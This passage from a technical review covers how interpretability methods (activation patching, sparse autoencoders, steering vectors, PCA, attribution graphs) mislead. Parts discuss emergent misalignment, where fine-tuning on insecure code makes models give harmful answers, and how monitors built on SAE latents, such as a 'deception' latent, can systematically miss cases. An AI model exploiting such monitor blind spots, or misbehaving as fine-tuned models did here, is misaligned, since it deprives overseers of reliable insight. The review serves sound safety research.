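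Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. They take the 4.2% of changed answers to mean that the experiment found nothing. The reduction in preference can also look large when little has changed, since a drop in the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as about 50%. This criticism of the measure is fair, but GPT-2 usually starts far from an even split. Its odds in favor of the correct name average about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in preference would bring them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with such an effect could change the answer. Their second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to defend because they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

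The warning still holds after the reply, although the test is less general than it first seemed. Removing the inert part reduced the MLP direction's effect by 71% and the main-activation direction's by only 9%, so the test does separate them in GPT-2. Comparing a direction with the whole activation is less conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the toy network's illusory direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation, and that the main-activation direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful, has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. They accept it because further experiments on the parts of the model before and after it gave consistent results.

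Patching can create activations that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this harmless if the rest of the model ignores the difference, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. The two cases are hard to tell apart in a real model because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to at least state the assumption that their patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

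### Latents that miss some of their own examples

An SAE latent that seems to detect a feature can also miss some instances of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that detect a word's first letter. Latent 6510 in one SAE seemed to detect words starting with S. But it did not activate on the word "short", although a linear probe could read the S from the same activation and the model could spell the word.

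Chanin and colleagues found the missing information in latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short". They call this feature absorption. The latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect when they first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe.

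This happens because training rewards the SAE for using few latents. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The activation for "short" contains $s+t$, which the SAE can represent with two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can instead give the "short" latent the combined direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and use only that latent, at a strength of about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal the difference, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

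Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature then did not activate when both were present, a fifth of the cases where it should have.

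They found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds that others had released, with more in wider and sparser ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend, but also finds that latents can fail to activate for other reasons. In some very sparse SAEs, the main latents for a letter were active on only 9% to 70% of its tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

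An absorbed feature undermines both the label and the ablation test. Ablating latent 6510 can't remove the information that "short" begins with S, because the latent is already inactive on that word. Labels usually come from text that activates the latent, and that text can't reveal which words the latent misses. A better test starts from a list of words beginning with S and counts how many activate the latent. *SAEBench* gives the example of a latent that activates on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. Those misses might not matter for studying spelling. But a latent labeled "deception" could miss one kind of deception in the same way if that kind had its own latent, and a monitor built on the "deception" latent would miss that kind every time.

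### Averages that hide opposite effects

Evidence that a direction controls a behavior usually comes from an average over many prompts. If steering raises the behavior's score by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average effect is +0.8. The summary "This direction increases the behavior" is then wrong for 40% of prompts, even though it is true on average.

Steering can have the intended effect on average and the opposite effect on many individual examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of two-option questions about traits and behaviors. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the trait-matching answer changed as they increased the steering strength. In several sets, that preference fell on nearly half of the questions. *Understanding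 (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared directions derived from different types of prompt. All of them had a positive average effect, yet 29% to 43% of examples moved in the opposite direction.

The answer format partly explains this. Tan and colleagues made the trait-matching answer A as often as B, but steering toward corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) was still easier when that answer was B, and steering toward claims of self-awareness was easier when it was A. In some datasets, the format accounted for much of the variation in how well steering worked across questions. They conclude that a steering direction may not correspond to the intended concept, so the average effect can hide a mislabeled direction as well as examples steered the wrong way.

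Researchers can partly predict which steering directions will be unreliable. If the activation differences averaged to make a steering direction point in many different directions, the average represents few of them well. The 2025 study found that steering works better when the differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the average also stabilizes with fewer examples in these cases.

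Increasing the steering strength is a poor remedy. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths did not work on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 affected almost all of them, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

An average can also make a cause look more general than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE latent that seemed important for the indirect object task, but its activations showed it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. A good summary would say that the latent helps with that order, rather than with the task in general. The paper recommends reporting the variation between examples along with the average, but warns against trying different ways of splitting the data until something fits. A split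 found that way needs to be tested on new prompts.

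## Low-rank summaries and simplified models

A low-rank summary selects directions only by how much the activations vary along them, so it can omit the one that matters to the model's behavior even when it keeps many more directions than a single-feature explanation.

### What truncation keeps

Take activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with their average subtracted. The first principal component is the direction $v$ of length 1 with the largest variance, $\frac1n\sum_i(v\cdot h_i)^2$. It also gives the smallest reconstruction error, by Pythagoras's theorem:

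$$\|h_i\|^2=(v\cdot h_i)^2+\|h_i-(v\cdot h_i)\,v\|^2$$

The left side doesn't depend on $v$, so a direction that makes the first term on the right larger on average makes the second term, the squared error, smaller on average. Each later component does the same with what the earlier ones left over.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds all the components at once. If the activations are the rows of a matrix $H$, then

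$$H=\sum_j s_j\,u_jv_j^\top,\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge0$$

Here the $v_j$ are the principal directions, $u_j$ lists how far each example extends along $v_j$ relative to the other examples, and $s_j$ sets the overall size. Truncated SVD keeps the first $k$ terms. Its total squared error is the sum of the dropped $s_j^2$, and by the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank $k$ has a smaller error.

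Researchers truncate weight matrices in the same way, but the theorem then guarantees the smallest squared error only in the weights. That error matches the average squared error in the matrix's output only if the inputs vary equally in every direction, which real activations don't.

In both cases the optimum minimizes squared error, which is different from error in behavior. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, $x$ with variance 99 and $y$ with variance 1. The model answers "yes" if $y$ is positive and "no" if it is negative, and the two answers are equally likely. The best rank-one summary keeps $x$. It explains 99% of the variance but predicts the answer no better than chance, because $x$ is independent of $y$. A summary that kept only $y$ would explain 1% of the variance but predict every answer.

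The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If an earlier layer wrote $10y$ instead of $y$, the model would give the same answers, because multiplying by 10 doesn't change the sign. But the second coordinate would have a variance of 100, so the rank-one summary would keep it and drop $x$.

*The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) proves that, in a more extreme case, principal components can retain more than 99.9999% of the variance and lose all information about a rare, harmful event. The best possible classifier using those components gives the same answer every time, but it is still almost always right because the event is rare. Neither retained variance nor accuracy therefore reveals the loss. Tembine proposes giving examples of the harmful event more weight before computing the components. This helps with fraud or known diseases, but not with a failure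 that nobody has identified yet.

### Simplified models on new inputs

One safeguard is to run the model with its truncated activations and compare the outputs with those of the original model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

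Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets, so "([]){}" is allowed and "([)]" is not. They used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and 200,000 training sequences. Each model had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and activations with 32 entries. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers scored predictions only for closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets.

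An attention head computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. The product of one token's query with an earlier token's key determines how much information moves from the earlier token to the later one. Component plots suggested that the second layer's queries and keys encoded nesting depth, which would let each token find the latest bracket at its own depth. Earlier researchers had written a similar algorithm by hand, so a low-rank summary had a good chance of working.

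Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first two used queries and keys collected on 1,000 training sequences. One kept only their top few SVD directions, and the other grouped them into clusters and replaced each query or key with the center of its nearest cluster. The third used no data and gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring token.

A simplified model with four SVD directions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training set filled with different types of bracket. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. On deeper nesting, the original was about 75% accurate, and a simplified version with eight directions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Simplifying the model by clustering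 produced similar gaps.

The third simplification matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An overseer who relied on it would overestimate what the model can do with deep nesting, whereas the SVD version would lead them to underestimate it.

Friedman and colleagues trace the SVD errors to a coarse feature, the parity of bracket depth. Matching brackets always sit at depths of the same parity (both odd or both even), and the queries and keys represent parity prominently. The simplified models kept parity but lost precision about the exact depth, so they tended to attend to brackets whose depth was off by a multiple of two. That may rarely matter in easy sequences, where few other brackets compete for attention.

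They suggest two reasons why truncation loses the finer information. First, the components came from training data, so directions that the model uses only for greater depths would hardly appear in them. Fitting the components on more varied data could fix this. Second, a feature can be important for generalization while accounting for little variance, like $y$ in the example above, and more data would not necessarily help with that.

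The simplified models failed even on ordinary samples from the training distribution. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from that distribution, almost all of them had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those on long sequences with new patterns. A researcher who checked only the familiar test set, which contained sequences of at most 30 tokens, would have missed these failures. Length can't fully explain them, since the simplified models also made errors on new patterns of 32 tokens or fewer.

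The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. These models had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Friedman and colleagues truncated one head at a time and compared each simplified model with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The match was not visibly worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding text in human-written code also helps to predict the right bracket.

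The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the nearby text often determines, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For one head, the gap was especially large on repeated names. With 16 of that head's 64 dimensions left, the model made its original prediction 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other languages. The head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Precise copying apparently depends on the dimensions that truncation drops.

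Friedman and colleagues also tested a third task, translating simple instructions into sequences of commands. They found no gap when the instructions used a familiar verb in new combinations, and a small but consistent gap when the sequences were longer than in training. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown. It could well be larger, because interpretations usually simplify many components at once.

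### Patterns that smooth data produce by themselves

People also plot the first principal component against the second and interpret the shape, but some shapes appear even when there is nothing to interpret.

A random walk is the clearest case. Start at zero and add an independent random step each time, in a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that for a walk of $n$ steps, the variance along component $k$ is approximately proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, its share of the total is

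$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component therefore explains about 61% of the variance and the first two about 76%, although the walk has no preferred direction. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. Because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second component against the first produces a parabola. The formulas closely matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

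This matters for any plot of a network changing over time. Earlier researchers had noticed that most of the variation in a network's parameters during training lies in two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift, so the pattern may not reveal anything specific about training. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* applies the same warning to plots that follow an activation from layer to layer, because unrelated additions from successive layers would also trace out a smooth curve.

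Smooth data can also produce wavelike principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a result by Maxwell Shinn on "phantom oscillations" in brain recordings. Suppose each recording contains one smooth bump, which comes earlier in some recordings and later in others. The principal components oscillate even though no recording does. This is because moments close in time vary together throughout the recordings, and waves are the most efficient set of directions for describing such data. Components of natural images are wavelike for the same reason. In gene-expression data, *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* traces a common horseshoe shape to wavelike components and reproduces these components in simulated data.

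Component plots can also miss real structure. Dyer and Kording show that a cloud of random points and a line drawing of a dinosaur can have the same principal components. In the modular division experiment described earlier, Saurez and colleagues found that when the linear probe failed, the component plot showed scattered points instead of the usual ordered circle, although the model had learned the task.

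An arch or a wave can still reflect a real process that changes smoothly, but the shape needs to be compared with what a random walk or randomly shifted data of similar smoothness would give.

### Low-rank accounts of fine-tuning

The best case for low-rank summaries comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a low-rank addition to it. With rank one, the new output is

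$$W'h=Wh+(a\cdot h)\,b$$

A rank-1 adapter measures the activation along one direction $a$ and adds a multiple of another direction $b$. This small change can be enough to teach a demanding task. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), an adapter cut from rank 16 to rank 1 had only 0.09% as many parameters as the model. It still answered all 128 questions correctly on one spatial reasoning test, and 196 to 199 out of 200 on another. Removing the worked solutions from the training data, however, reduced accuracy. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning nearly as much as full fine-tuning in most cases, and low-rank adapters usually closed the remaining gap.

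These results show that a low-rank *change* is enough to produce the behavior, but the mechanism behind the behavior may not be low-rank, because the change may work by activating complicated abilities that the model already had. A summary of the adapter would leave those abilities out.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later researchers produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports moderate to high overlap between the directions in which fine-tuning shifts activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This overlap is consistent with a shared low-rank cause, but it isn't enough to establish one.

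*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested such a cause by intervention in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflected who was supposedly speaking. The top four directions of this difference gave a "persona" subspace for each of four subjects.

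The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. This is less impressive than it sounds, because subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more (0.80 against 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap). The interventions are much better evidence:

- Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing.
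- Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest rate. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Removing the subspace raised coherence, so the drop in misaligned answers to 0% wasn't due to incoherent text. Together with the random controls, this is a stronger test than most low-rank accounts have passed.

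But removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on. The experiment therefore can't show that the subspace specifically causes misalignment to spread, since the model never learned the behavior it would have generalized from. The account was also of little use for fixing the problem. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning failed to remove the tendency, and removing the subspace from the weight updates during training had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). These results all come from one model.

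A summary can also use too few directions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that in a larger Qwen model, the effect of steering grew quickly up to about four directions and leveled off at ten, so a one-direction account would have understated it.

Other low-rank signs of misalignment have been less reliable. Earlier work had reported that the direction of a rank-one adapter turns sharply when misalignment emerges. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model Nadaf used on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a sharp turn only in the first phase, and concluded that such signs do not consistently track misaligned behavior.

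The behavior was partly an artifact of answer length. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist becoming misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A direction that seemed to explain the rapid recovery might therefore have been a direction for long answers.

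## What sparse autoencoders leave out

A low-rank summary describes every activation with the same few directions. A sparse autoencoder is more flexible because it can use a different few for each activation, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. But it still uses only a few at a time, which usually leaves out part of the activation.

### Why sparsity causes errors

An SAE has two steps. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$ of latent strengths, and a decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation of the activation:

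$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and training sets the constants $b$ and $c$ along with the two matrices. In the standard early design, training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty like the one for sparse probes, and it pushes most strengths to zero.

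The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small. Suppose an activation extends a distance $a$ along one latent's direction and no other latent overlaps with it. The best strength minimizes $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives

$$z=a-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Every active latent is therefore too weak by $\lambda/2$, and any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears. With $\lambda=0.2$, a request that scores 1.05 in the toy refusal model would score 0.95 after reconstruction, so the model would comply instead of refusing.

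Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a design called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. But a fixed $k$ can drop features when an activation contains more than $k$ of them. For example, if an activation contains 100 features of equal strength at right angles to one another, and the dictionary has one latent for each, an SAE with $k=64$ drops 36 of them and loses 36% of the activation's squared length.

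A larger dictionary can reduce the reconstruction error by giving common combinations of features their own latents. In the extreme case, it could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with $k=1$. Gao and colleagues call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting", so zero reconstruction error is not a sensible goal in itself.

Real SAEs are a long way from that extreme. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, in which one part shrinks as the dictionary grows and another depends only on $k$. The second part is

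$$e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

SAEs would leave about 20% of the variance in activations unexplained for $k=32$ and 18% for $k=128$, however large the dictionary. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated well beyond any SAE trained so far. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor, and suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure that SAEs can't capture.

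### The splice test

Whatever a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out affects the model's behavior only if later layers use it. The splice test checks this by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction as the model runs, then measuring how much cross-entropy loss increases. Researchers calculate loss recovered from the same replacement, but they compare the increase to a floor.

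Gao and colleagues used this test in 2024 for their compute comparison with GPT-4. They also found that, for a fixed number of active latents, SAEs with lower reconstruction error reliably increased the model's loss less when their reconstructions were spliced in. This relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

Splicing an autoencoder's reconstruction into a model can also change the model's output without changing its loss. Suppose the original model gives the correct next word, "Rome", a probability of 50% and "Milan" 40%, while the spliced model gives "Rome" 50% and "Paris" 40%. The loss is the same because it depends only on the probability of "Rome". The KL divergence between the two models' predictions would show the difference.

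Two errors of the same size can have different effects on the output. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random activations at the same distance from the original. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random activations did. Gurnee called these errors pathological, but later work found that the gap disappeared when the random baseline was instead the difference between two real activations. A random direction probably overlaps little with the directions the model uses, while SAE errors and real differences overlap with them more. If so, SAE errors do more harm than their size alone would suggest, but no more than real differences of the same size.

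### Dark matter

Engels and colleagues call the variance that an SAE fails to explain "dark matter", and tested whether it has any structure. They took SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$h-\hat h\approx Bh$$

On about 97,000 held-out activations, this explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe that predicted only the squared size of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that squared size.

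An error is linearly predictable if, for example, the SAE ignores a direction altogether. The SAE for the toy refusal model had no latent for (0.8, −0.6, 0), so its error on an activation $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ is always

$$(0.8h_1-0.6h_2)\,(0.8,-0.6,0)$$

which is a linear function of the activation. By contrast, a TopK SAE may drop a feature only when 64 others happen to be stronger. No fixed matrix can fully predict an error that switches on and off like that.

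The two parts of the error respond differently to a larger dictionary. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linearly predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active latents. In other layers, the nonlinear part did decrease somewhat. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries alone will never remove the nonlinear part.

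The model uses the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues repeated the splice test with each part of the error added back to the reconstruction, and each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. They suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn. They tested this by training a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other part, and descriptions of its latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate at predicting when the latents were active. Both differences are in the expected direction but too small to show that the two parts are different in kind.

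A better encoder didn't help much either. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose the latents for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed.

### When one direction dominates

How much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves out, known as its "dark matter", is hard to judge from the usual score, the share of variance explained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an SAE can explain nearly all of the variance while missing a large part of almost everything it is supposed to describe.

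The cause is that early layers in many language models write extremely large values into a few entries of the activation for a few tokens, often the first one in the text. These "massive activations" attract attention from other tokens and can be much the same whatever the text is about. They are so large that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied.

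Let $w$ be that component's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained is a weighted average of the error along the component and the error everywhere else:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

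The reported score therefore understates the error in the rest of the activation by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$. With $w=0.97$, as in GPT-2, the factor is 33, so a reported 0.4% unexplained means about 13% of the rest is unexplained. The formula matched the measured ratios to within 0.2%. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, so the score understated that error by a factor of about 890.

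An SAE that misses a third of that variance doesn't necessarily miss a third of the behavior, since variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. Still, a reader who sees "99.96% explained" would naturally assume the SAE had missed almost nothing.

The dominant direction also distorts which latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by how much the loss rises when they ablate each one. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE on GPT-2 from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no close match in the new SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would instead expect training to find the most important latents most reliably.

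Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and an SAE has the latents (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). With a strength of 5 each, they add up to (6, 0), a perfect reconstruction, because their sideways parts cancel. If a researcher ablates the first latent, what remains is (3, −4), which has a large sideways error that was in neither the original activation nor the reconstruction. The loss may rise sharply, making the latent look vital. But another training run could reconstruct the same direction from latents at different angles and never learn this one.

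Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the first component. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

TopK permits these arrangements because it limits the number of active latents but not their strengths. An L1 penalty prevents this problem, although it also causes shrinkage. In the example, the two tilted latents have a total strength of 10, whereas a single latent along (1, 0) would need only 6, so the penalty favors the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

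Their main correction is to take the first component out of the activations, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before the activation returns to the model. They call this a bypass. It had several benefits:

- In affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.
- The splice cost fell by up to 44%.
- The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models.

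The bypass corrects the misleading score and stabilizes the ranking, but it recovers little of the missing variance in most models. Even in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 22% of the variance outside the first component is still missing with the bypass. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. For an existing SAE, researchers can get a similarly stable ranking by leaving out the latents (at most 4% of the dictionary) that partly align with the first component.

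Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings pick better latents for controlling a model. They patched five of the top 50 latents. The patch had to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of the sentence changed, but not when a different noun changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected ranking, it worked 7.1% of the time in GPT-2, 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component is less dominant, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking. A reproducible ranking is clearly better than an irreproducible one, but it can still select latents that give very little control.

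Many published SAEs do not have this problem. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the first component was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total. This is partly because some developers rescale activations or discard extreme ones before training. The same OpenAI SAE has a ratio of 1.03 on rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones, so anyone reporting variance explained should also state the scale used to measure it. For Qwen Scope the ratio was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme 0.8% of activations.

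### Error nodes

An average error score can't show whether the missing part mattered for a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) includes the missing part in the explanation itself. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs from that layer onward.

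When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder, the modified model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To explain a particular answer, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt. This guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, but the corrected model may still work differently inside.

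They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt led to the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder missed. Each connection shows how much one node adds to another. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain what causes the errors.

An error node can change a model's decision even when latents account for most of it. Suppose a model refuses if some quantity exceeds 1, and on one prompt the latents contribute 0.7 to it and an error node contributes 0.5. The latents account for 58% of the total, but without the error node the model would have complied. An account that left out the error node would describe the latents' contributions correctly but fail to explain why the model refused.

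The share of influence that latents miss also grows over a chain of steps. If latents account for 80% of the input at each step, then only 64% of the influence over two steps runs through latents alone. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, latents and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt.

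Shortening a graph for human readers leaves more unexplained. For one acronym prompt, the graph accounted for 87% of the input with 236 nodes, 70% with 55 and 58% with 27. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors, so these percentages reflect what the shorter graphs leave out.

Sometimes the error nodes hide almost everything of interest. In one example, a user asked for a program to search for passwords and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and latents related to refusal were active just before its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They note that the transcoder does better on typical text, which this prompt doesn't resemble. But overseers will often want explanations of how a model handles such unusual prompts.

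There is some evidence that SAE errors carry specific information as well as noise. The blog post *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines circuits of SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject in phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the error nodes from the model's main activation did far more damage than removing those from the MLPs and attention. In a comment, one of the researchers adds that copying in the errors from a prompt with a different subject moved the model toward the other verb form. If these preliminary results hold up, the errors contain information about which verb form is correct.

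An attribution graph can have small error nodes and still omit the most important step. The method holds fixed how much each token attends to every other token, so the graph doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph showed that the answer came from information at the token "B", but not how the model selected the correct option.

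### Better dictionaries, visible errors or neurons

Researchers have responded to these gaps in three ways, the most obvious of which is to build better dictionaries. This has brought some progress. On the same prompt, a cross-layer transcoder traced 61% of the influence back to the prompt, compared with 37% for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small set of always-available directions to SAEs to cover the parts of the activation that SAEs fail to learn. Delisle and Tan's bypass uses just one such direction. But neither approach removes most of the error, and improving one score can worsen another. When Qwen's activations were rescaled so that all directions varied about equally, the error outside the first component fell by 39.4%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its usual value.

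A more modest response is to keep the imperfect dictionary and report its error next to the explanation. If the explanation is about why a model refused a particular prompt, it would be useful to report the error on that prompt outside any dominant direction and the KL divergence after splicing in the reconstruction. The researcher could also patch in the error from a similar prompt that the model answered. If this changed the refusal as much as patching the latents named in the explanation did, the explanation would be missing a cause. These measurements help readers judge whether the explanation is adequate for their purpose, though they don't make it more complete.

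The third response is to study the model's own neurons. An MLP's output is, apart from a constant, exactly a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_j a_j(h)\,u_j$$

Here $a_j(h)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $u_j$ is the fixed direction it adds. There is no second network to train and no reconstruction error. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

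*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that this was a mistake. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable.

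Cammarata's essay suggests that many of the remaining mixtures come from neurons branching out from one concept to related ones during training, rather than from superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

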